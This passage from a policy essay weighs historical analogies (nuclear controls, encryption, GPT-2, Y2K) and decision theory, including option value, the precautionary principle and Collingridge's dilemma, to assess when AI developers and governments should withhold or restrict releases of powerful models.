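- International security. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that the threat of sabotage against AI infrastructure would discourage any state from seeking dominance.
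- International institutions and agreements. Many works consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and most of them stress how poorly it would transfer.
- Domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to demonstrate that risks stay below a set level. Hatz finds this group of works the most optimistic.

Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can draw on it for terms to describe rivalry between states and for warnings from policies that failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once considered similar ones.

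The review describes how researchers use the analogy, but it doesn't test whether their recommendations would work. Its selection rules also favour the analogy, since a researcher who thinks nuclear history irrelevant to AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. A deeper problem, which Hatz acknowledges, is that nuclear weapons arrived only once, so nobody can see what would have happened under other policies.

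### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Looking at several technologies helps with this problem. In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer rated four technologies on characteristics that affect how governments can control them.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
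| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then matched these profiles to possible futures for AI. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may fit. If the risks turn out to be small, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers the approach to genetic engineering, in which scientists and public bodies agree on rules.

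This is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles, because different AI products can fit different profiles. But some ratings are debatable. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as not dual-use, based on policy at the time of Asilomar, although the Soviet Union was already building its secret weapons programme then. The table also leaves out whether a release can be reversed, which is the main difference between hosted access and open weights.

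### The critics of the nuclear model

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is mostly software, which leaves no such traces and has uses throughout the economy.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a 1950s bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of an AI model depends on how good it is, so a control that keeps a rival one generation behind is more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons.

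Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks both supporters and critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology oversimplify. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that governments had to negotiate that line. She is replying to critics, who often say that nuclear technology has such a clear line and AI does not.

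Hatz replies to the critics that researchers can learn from a comparison even when it fails. Working out why IAEA-style inspections would not suit software led several researchers to consider controlling chips instead. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify a politician or executive citing the IAEA as evidence that a similar agency would succeed.

The critics also rely on analogies. Afina and Lewis suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a better model, as does AI Frontiers. But the FDA can order a trial or restrict a drug because companies need its permission to sell, and once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator no longer has any permission to withhold.

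### A test for any comparison

The first step is to restate the comparison as a causal claim, because "AI is like uranium" is too vague to check. A usable version would include why the controls worked: "Controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because nobody could build them without uranium, and the same is true of chips and dangerous AI."

Seven features matter in most such claims. The table applies them to uranium, encryption and three things people propose to control in AI, assuming the AI model is good at finding software flaws.

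| Feature | Enriched uranium | Encryption software | Hosted model | Open weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a physical bottleneck? | Yes | No | The developer's servers | Only the hardware to run them | Yes, with few makers |
| Can others detect its use? | Often, from traces | Often, but not the contents | The developer can | Rarely | Less easily than uranium |
| Is it easy to copy? | No | Yes | Only by stealing the weights | Yes | No |
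| Can anyone reverse a release? | Sometimes | No | Mostly | No | New sales only |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Over years | Over months | Over months | Over a year or two |
| Who gains most? | States | Anyone with secrets | Users the developer admits | Anyone with hardware and skill | AI developers and cloud companies |
| Can defence catch up? | Hardly | It is a defence | If repairs are quick | If repairs came first | Controls may buy time for it |

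A comparison can hold despite several mismatches if its causal claim doesn't depend on them. For example, uranium is radioactive and chips are not, which matters a great deal for finding hidden stocks but very little for deciding whether to license a sale.

The final step is to look for a case with the same features and the opposite result. For example, two cases from genetics suggest that scientists can sometimes, but not always, stop dangerous work by agreeing to. Geneticists widely observed the halt they called for in 1974. Many geneticists also called for a halt to editing the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited babies. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison.

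Vermeer points out that the 1970s researchers were a small group discussing a narrow question of laboratory safety. Embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that no experiment could resolve. The 1974 case therefore supports only a narrower lesson, that voluntary halts can hold when a small group agrees on the hazard. AI developers had no such agreement in 2023, when an open letter asked for a moratorium. Vermeer notes that even many of the letter's signatories ignored it.

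### "Control AI like uranium"

Controls on nuclear materials have worked better than people expected. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But chips can still be smuggled. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months by falsifying shipping papers.

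At roughly $25,000 per chip, the shipment comes to about 6,400 chips. The largest developers train their models on far more, but if 64 of these chips can run an open model as large as Kimi K3, the shipment could run a hundred copies. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing the training of new leading models than at stopping people from using existing ones.

They also weaken with time. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years, so an official who sets a limit on chips has to keep revising it. The amount of uranium needed to make a bomb has not fallen like that.

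The comparison with nuclear technology does not hold for models with open weights. Anyone who downloads a trained model skips training, which is the step that needs the most chips. Enriched uranium, the nuclear equivalent of a trained model, cannot be downloaded.

The comparison with nuclear material is more reasonable for a hosted model, because the weights stay in a few guarded places, but it still fails on detection. Nuclear inspectors can check how much material a plant has against how much it should have. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft.

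Another nuclear case had the same bottleneck but the opposite result. In 1946 the United States passed a law that put nuclear material and know-how under government control, hoping to preserve its monopoly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. The American Baruch Plan for international control also failed, partly because Soviet leaders thought it would lock in the American lead.

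The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. A physical bottleneck makes control feasible, but governments still have to want it. Röhrlich writes that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

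### "AI controls will fail like encryption controls"

The causal claim is that if people can copy software for free, it will reach everyone who wants it, so restrictions will burden only those who obey them. Gomes similarly argues that no single country can contain open-weight models because they are easy to copy across borders.

This is largely right about weights that are already public. Vermeer likewise warns governments against relying heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and notes that free-speech protections could complicate such controls in the United States, as they did with encryption.

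Vermeer thinks the encryption controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. For intelligence agencies this was a poor result, because motivated users were probably the people whose messages they most wanted to read. An AI developer worried about hacking might be fairly satisfied with the same result, because spies would get the capability but most petty criminals, who mattered more in Commey's calculations, would not.

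Encryption is mainly a defence. As more people used it, most of them became safer, and governments found it harder to listen in. A model that finds software flaws helps intruders as well as defenders, so its spread may not make most people safer.

The claim is weakest for hosted models. People who used PGP could pass on copies of the program, while users of a hosted model receive only its answers. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published methods, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model. A developer that keeps its weights private therefore gains some time before competitors catch up.

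Chips can't be copied like software, so that part of the claim doesn't apply to them, but the commercial lesson does. American software companies lost customers to foreign rivals during the encryption controls, and AI Frontiers predicts that chip controls will encourage substitutes in the same way. It describes such controls as a way to gain time and argues that governments should decide in advance how to use that time.

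The lasting damage from deliberately weakened encryption products deserves more attention than the headline claim. Vermeer reports that in 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio standard that emergency services use. A rule that leaves defenders with a weaker AI model could do similar harm, because the flaws they fail to find will remain in their systems after the rule ends.

The history of encryption also includes a case with the opposite result. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to stop public funding of cryptography research and warned the organisers of a conference that the event might break arms-export rules. Both efforts failed. In 1979 the agency began discussing its concerns openly, and academics accepted a limited security review of their research.

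That arrangement worked until banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption and the consensus collapsed. Controls on easily copied knowledge can therefore last for a while if the people who have the knowledge agree to them and few customers want it. AI developers already have many customers, so the later years of the encryption controls are the better guide to AI.

### "GPT-2 was harmless, so this warning is false too"

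In *The Company Who Cried Wolf*, Ormond (2026) called Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview "clever theatre" and compared it to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, led research at OpenAI that year, and Ormond thought he was reusing a launch strategy.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was milder than people remember. In the original announcement, quoted in Shibuya's *GPT-2* (2022), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and called its release decision an experiment. The announcement didn't predict a catastrophe, so the absence of one doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

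The argument is also more about the speaker than the technology. Someone who exaggerated once may do so again, which is a legitimate reason to discount a warning. How much to discount it depends on the other evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in ten is dangerous and that a developer warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 25%. After a false alarm, an observer might decide that the developer actually warns about 60% of harmless models. The next warning would then raise the chance from 10% to only 14%.

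Now suppose outsiders run a test that 90% of dangerous models trigger and only 5% of harmless ones do. If the model triggers it, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 75%, compared with 86% if there had been no earlier false alarm. A developer's poor record therefore matters a lot when its word is the only evidence, but much less once outsiders can test the model.

An April 2026 article in Mint followed roughly this reasoning. It recalled GPT-2 and advised readers to be wary of a company that tests its own product. But it concluded that "this time, he might be right", because the flaws were severe and companies such as Google, a direct competitor, had joined the effort to fix them.

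In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus was more sceptical, but he also gave better reasons than the comparison with GPT-2. He quoted a security specialist who asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped. Testers can answer these questions, and the answers could change a sceptic's mind, but no finding about Mythos can change what happened with GPT-2.

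The conclusions a developer can draw from GPT-2's harmlessness also depend on how people will access the new model. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs much better evidence than GPT-2's example, because it can't correct a mistake as it could with a hosted model. GPT-2 is not evidence about controlling AI through chips, because nobody proposed to control it that way.

### Convenient examples and famous disasters

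Many bad comparisons rest on examples picked to fit the argument. In a 2019 forum thread about GPT-2, *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, one participant wrote that people can misuse cars, aircraft and rockets, but "that doesn't mean we don't drive, fly, or explore outer space". This is true, but the same examples would support strict control equally well, because drivers need licences, regulators certify aircraft, and governments restrict the export of rockets.

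Sam Altman made a similar choice when he told the US Senate in 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. The agency was established more than a decade after the war, and after the Baruch Plan had failed. Someone who counts only the successful attempt will overestimate the next one's chance of success.

Another mistake is to count only famous disasters. Mint noted that developers had built far more powerful models than GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon". But a technology can do a great deal of harm without causing a famous disaster. Language and image models of the same years helped people make cloned voices and sexualised images. The mistake can also make a technology look more dangerous than it is. Chernobyl is much better known than the deaths from coal smoke, which are far more numerous.

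Another problem with lists of famous events is that survivors write them. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that societies have always adapted to great disruptions, including the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. Makrehchi describes its effects as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". European states did absorb them, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive, and most of the people living in the Americas died.

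### The year 2000 problem

A danger that people worked to prevent is harder still to judge. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years, and about $100 billion in the United States alone, checking and rewriting them before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the lack of disruption at Y2K. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether Y2K had been "the biggest global con of all time". The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reported that supporters of the repairs saw the lack of disruption as evidence that the money had been well spent. Neither conclusion follows, because there would have been little disruption whether the repairs worked or the bug was harmless.

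A better method is to compare places that prepared thoroughly with places that did not. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, did this and concluded that most of the money was wasted. There was no serious trouble in Italy, which began late and repaired only critical systems, in Eastern European countries, which did very little, or among the many small American businesses that were unprepared.

Quiggin also thought the evidence was available in advance. Consultants had expected about 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, as companies began using dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many still to come, but no failures had been reported in critical systems, so by the same ratio none would follow there. The conclusion is a little too strong, since repairs were well under way by 1999 and may have prevented some of the early failures.

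Supporters of the repairs disputed the comparison between countries. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that large companies in Italy and Spain did act, even if their governments said little, and that countries which started early helped the others. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) adds that countries which started late could use American diagnostic software, and that many organisations fixed problems quietly. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found some in those countries.

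Quiggin replied that if starting late and borrowing other people's tools worked so well, Australia should have done the same. But not every country could have done so, because somebody had to develop the tools. Supporters have a harder time explaining the small businesses, most of which seem to have waited for something to break and then fixed it. Quiggin had recommended this cheap strategy for everything except a few critical systems.

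On balance, the repairs to critical systems probably prevented some failures, but much of the other spending achieved little. One of the larger fears was that small chips built into lifts, medical devices and other equipment would fail. Forecasters initially expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests in late 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%.

In *Y2K 2.0*, Dash (2026) compares the software flaws that AI models are finding to the Y2K bug. Dash believes that experts prevented the worst in 2000, but points out that this time nobody knows which systems are affected or "what date the new millennium starts".

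A third difference, that hackers have intentions and the date bug had none, matters more for anyone who uses the year 2000 as a reason to relax. When a payroll program failed, staff could see the failure and correct it the next morning. An intruder who exploits a flaw tries to stay hidden and may have copied the data before anyone notices. Waiting for something to break is therefore a much worse strategy against hackers, even if it was the right one in 2000.

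If defenders get an AI model first and no wave of attacks follows, it will be just as hard to tell why. A developer can make this easier by recording beforehand what it expects to happen to similar systems that those defenders don't protect.

Even a clear false alarm would be weak evidence that a different warning is false. Quiggin's 2009 Crooked Timber post *An echo of Y2K* contrasts the thin evidence for a computer catastrophe with the vast scientific literature on climate change. Someone can consistently doubt the Y2K warning and accept the climate one, as long as their reason is the difference in evidence.

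### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Quiggin reports an Italian official's estimate that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was and only 20% thought it serious. A footnote remarks that the other 80% were "correct in their evaluation", but most of them can't have evaluated the problem, since they didn't know what it was. They happened to be right, and would probably have been just as unconcerned if the problem had been serious.

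When very large numbers of small firms skip the work and all escape harm, it is more likely that the danger to them was small than that they were all lucky. The CFO's headline instead calls companies that skipped the work "plain lucky", which could be true of a few.

To judge a decision fairly, we have to consider what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it. Frances Kelsey was right to hold back thalidomide because its maker hadn't shown it to be safe, and she would have been right even if the drug had turned out to be harmless. The Senate committee defended the American spending on similar grounds, saying that in 1998 and early 1999 the risks of inaction looked "too dire to justify a lesser effort".

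That is the right kind of defence, but only for the period it covers. By late 1999 the tests on embedded chips had removed much of the reason for alarm. The committee had been urging people to prepare for almost two years, and it did not examine whether the final months of spending were still worthwhile.

Quiggin thinks few officials had reason to review their work afterwards. Like drug regulators, they risked more blame for doing too little than for doing too much, and if nothing happened they could credit their own efforts. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the problem. The only account its government published was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

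## Choosing between inaction and partial intervention under uncertainty

Officials who prepared for the year 2000 could not move their deadline, but a developer with a new model can usually wait. While it waits, nobody else gets the benefits, and flaws that the model could have found stay in people's software, even though the developer may feel that waiting commits it to nothing.

"Doing nothing" also means different things for developers and governments. A developer that does nothing with a finished model withholds it, while a government that does nothing lets the developer decide. Neither has a neutral default, so each has to compare inaction with full release, a full ban and the partial interventions between them, such as a delay, vetting or limits on some uses.

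### Two bad arguments from uncertainty

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the fallacy of arguing that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine.

Alexander gives the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Listing a hundred possible outcomes, with the aliens killing everyone in only one, would not make the chance of that outcome 1%, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. History also leaves the risk from advanced AI uncertain, because either of two records could serve as the base rate. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a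 dozen times.

Alexander was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position involves more than the fallacy. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He still supports AI safety research and has funded some. He mainly argues that the long stability most living Americans have known will end anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option. In his view, turning away from AI would bring upheaval without AI's benefits and might leave China in the lead.

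Alexander is right that calling a danger "distant" avoids the question of how likely it is, since a 1% chance and a 30% chance call for different precautions. But every release decision needs a comparison with the realistic alternative, and Cowen's is not a fallacy. Its weakness is that he is agnostic about the harms but confident that the benefits will be immense. His argument also concerns AI as a whole, so someone could accept it and still want three more months of testing before a developer publishes a particular model's weights.

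The opposite mistake is the argument made famous by the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do this. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives a real example. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime for anyone, including chemistry teachers, to post any description of bomb-making online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

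Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments are drawn to restricting a few AI companies because this puts the burden on whoever built the risky product, and the executive branch can do it alone. Better defences require new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. These differences make a restriction easier to adopt but have no bearing on whether it will work.

### What the chance to learn is worth

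*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed how to value a delay in decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development can't be undone, so preserving the wilderness keeps both options open. If people may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

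Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, a form of option value that the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, cannot reverse one of the choices and have an opportunity to learn, but they need not be risk-averse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights now would bring benefits of 4 in this period and 6 in the next. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause an irreversible loss of 80. The expected loss is 8, so publishing now is worth 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. A developer that could only choose between publishing now and never publishing would have a reason to publish.

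The developer could instead offer restricted access first, which brings a benefit of only 1 in this period, and use the time to test for danger. If it finds any, it never publishes the weights. If the tests are always right, the developer has a 90% chance of gaining the later benefit of 6, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

If the tests can't find anything, waiting only delays the same risk. Restricted access followed by publication is worth 1 + 6 − 8 = −1. Never publishing is worth 1, still less than the 2 from publishing at once.

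Most real tests fall between these extremes. Let p be the chance that the tests find a danger if there is one. Waiting, and then publishing only if they find nothing, is worth:

1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (1 − p) × (6 − 80) = 7.4p − 1

The last term on the left covers the case where a dangerous model passes the tests. Waiting yields the same 2 as publishing now when p is 3/7.4, or about 41%.

| Chance that tests find an existing danger | Value of waiting, then publishing if they find none | Best choice at the start |
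|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | Publish now |
| 27% | 1 | Publish now |
| 41% | 2 | Either |
| 70% | 4.2 | Wait |
| 100% | 6.4 | Wait |

The 27% row gives the threshold for a developer that has already waited. Below that rate, a clean result is such weak evidence that the developer would do better to keep the weights private permanently.

The break-even rate of 41% is very sensitive to the other numbers. If the chance of danger is 5% instead of 10%, publishing now is worth 6, and the tests have to find 81% of dangers for waiting to be the better choice. Below a chance of about 4%, even perfect tests would not justify the delay. False alarms also raise the break-even rate, from 41% to 55% if the tests wrongly flag one safe model in five.

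The benefit lost by restricting access matters as much as the quality of the tests. If restricted access produced a benefit of 2 in this period instead of 1, never publishing would be as good as publishing now, so waiting would be no worse than publishing now, however poor the tests were. A developer that offers public hosted access while testing therefore needs to learn much less from the tests to justify waiting than one that keeps the model entirely to itself.

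The example leaves out the risk that someone steals the weights while the developer waits. It also assumes that the whole loss of 80 depends on this developer's choice. If attackers would soon find a substitute, as in Commey's model, waiting prevents less of that loss.

A staged decision creates an option only if it meets certain requirements. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, takes three from earlier management research: a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. A developer that announces a release date and means to keep it whatever the tests find has no decision left to make, so it accepts the drawbacks of waiting without gaining an option.

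### How much a delay can teach

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some of the industries that have switched will then be unable to switch back. An industry should therefore switch only when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. If industries differ only in how much damage misuse would do, those where it would do the least should switch first.

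Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. An example by Acemoglu and Lensman starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes's rule, 20 years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8%. The example also assumes that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

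If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years. This is surprisingly slow for a better technology, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that little is lost by a short delay in comparison. In the 2024 version of the article, they limit the result to technologies whose potential damage is large.

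Nobody should apply the figures of 40 or 60 years to an AI model that a better one will replace within months, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are. Their result on partial intervention is more useful. They prove that if companies bear only part of the damage they cause, some rule that bars the new technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date will do better than no rule. Releasing a model for general use while restricting its work on hacking and hazardous biology applies the same idea. The proof assumes that a regulator can identify the dangerous uses and that everyone obeys the rule, but criminals will not obey it.

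The case for delay also assumes that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examined what happens if harms show up only in real use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 per period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But wide use reveals whether it is harmful, so people can abandon it if it is and gain another 1 if it isn't, which adds 0.7 on average. The two periods together are worth 0.5 on average, so even a cautious planner should go ahead to learn.

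That calculation depends on being able to stop using the technology. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning gives an optimist a reason to slow down, even if harms appear only in use. Learning may also give a pessimist, who would otherwise not adopt the technology, a reason to try it on a limited scale.

Applied to release decisions, Gans's argument supports wide hosted access much better than open weights, because a hosted model has real users and the developer can still withdraw it. A developer should also ask where each possible harm would show up. Testers can find out on a simulated network whether a model can break in, but not how quickly hospitals will install repairs or how a generation of students will learn with a chatbot at hand. A long delay for laboratory tests will answer only the first of these questions. Learning from real use harms people, though, as it did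 with thalidomide, and they may not be the people who benefit.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why regulators so often seem to act at the wrong time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

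The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Policymakers who act on weak evidence may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) explains why the case for acting can weaken as evidence accumulates. When a harm spreads through connected systems, an early measure might stop it despite being based on little information, while a better-informed one might come too late to have any effect. Publishing weights is an extreme case because the developer loses almost all control over the model in a single day. Hosted access makes this change more gradual but doesn't remove the dilemma, because once thousands of companies have built products on a hosted model, withdrawing it will hurt them too.

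*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but considers it unacceptable to wait for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It proposes working now on the risks researchers can already foresee and postponing others until more is known about the relevant abilities. This relies on safety research keeping pace, so that researchers notice a postponed risk before it causes harm.

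Collingridge responded to the dilemma by favouring arrangements that people could adapt to new evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends starting with rules that produce information, so that regulators don't have to get the detailed limits right at once. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments hire experts, set up secure testing and obtain flexible legal powers now, because these things take years, but leave most detailed rules for later.

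Winter and Bullock worry that rules, too, are hard to reverse. A 1992 American law on home audio recording, for example, became mostly obsolete almost at once because its drafters had not anticipated what personal computers would do. So option value doesn't always favour regulation. A legislature that writes a detailed licensing system may close off choices just as a developer does when it publishes weights, although a legislature can repeal its law. Building capacity is also slow, so it does nothing about a model whose developer intends to publish it next week.

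### The precautionary principle

People who want to hold a technology back often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The 1992 Rio Declaration, signed at a United Nations conference, states a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, states a strong version. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

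Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle offers no guidance, because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied consistently, it would forbid both releasing a model that might help attackers and withholding one that might help a hospital keep attackers out.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at part of the problem. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, remember vivid dangers more easily than dull ones, and overlook the side effects of regulation, a habit he calls "system neglect". The German reactor closures fit this pattern.

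This objection refutes the strong version of the precautionary principle but not the weak one. The Rio wording only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, much as Alexander did. But it does little to help developers choose a measure, because they still have to work out which precautions are cost-effective.

Sunstein later proposed narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He recommended that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later, a rule that follows Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. He also recommended special precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic.

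However, Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A hospital can't get back a year in which it lacked a tool for finding flaws. Applying the principle therefore means asking which choice leaves people better able to correct a mistake. Withholding weights usually does, but not if attackers are about to get a similar model and defenders need the time more.

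### Losses without a limit

The case for withholding a model is strongest when the possible loss far exceeds any benefit. In the worked example, the loss was 80, and a developer that had waited could reasonably publish if its tests would have found at least 27% of dangers. The tests would have to find about 93% if the loss were 800, and more than 99% if it were 8,000. As the loss grows without limit, no imperfect test is good enough, and the developer should never publish.

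Some writers reach that conclusion by treating human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related legal argument that the risk of extinction brings AI under international law's precautionary principle and obliges states to regulate it.

Winter and Bullock reply that the possible benefits may also be unlimited, because a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, their expected losses are both infinite and can't be used to rank them. The comparison then depends on the probabilities again, which the argument seemed to make unnecessary. The argument from infinite loss is therefore too strong, since it would forbid almost anything. A very large but finite loss is still a good reason to require much better tests, and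 to keep a model hosted if tests that good don't exist.

Winter and Bullock make the same kind of argument themselves. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. They can defend treating this case differently, because wasted money is a bounded and familiar loss. But the argument would justify nearly any budget, so it doesn't help governments choose what to buy.

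In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe, because they will all die if nothing changes and such an AI might prevent many of those deaths. In his models, the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

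That conclusion depends on counting only people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges in an introductory note that it leaves out the aim of minimising extinction risk, which could point to a different timetable. The surgery analogy also fits most current releases poorly. Delaying the public release of a model that finds software flaws by three months may cause deaths, but only a few, so Bostrom's argument gives the developer little reason to skip the delay.

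### Strengthening defences instead

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and extended the argument in their 2026 essay.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject calculations like the worked example. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of past cases nor a known set of outcomes to calculate from, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

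They argue that restricting access fails this test because it relies on a single barrier. If the weights leak, or if training becomes much cheaper, the protection disappears all at once. Better defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Governments can pay experts to test the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, offer rewards for reporting flaws, and require companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders.

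A break-even calculation is useful even if the 10% estimate is unreliable, though the objection to made-up probabilities is sound. The calculation shows what someone would have to believe for waiting to be worthwhile. People who disagree about the danger may still agree that the planned tests would miss most of it, and therefore that this particular delay is pointless.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They were free to download, and they became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. The precedent is also weaker for the newest models, because a fuzzer typically reports that a program has crashed and a skilled person must turn that into a break-in, whereas Astra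 can find the flaw and exploit it.

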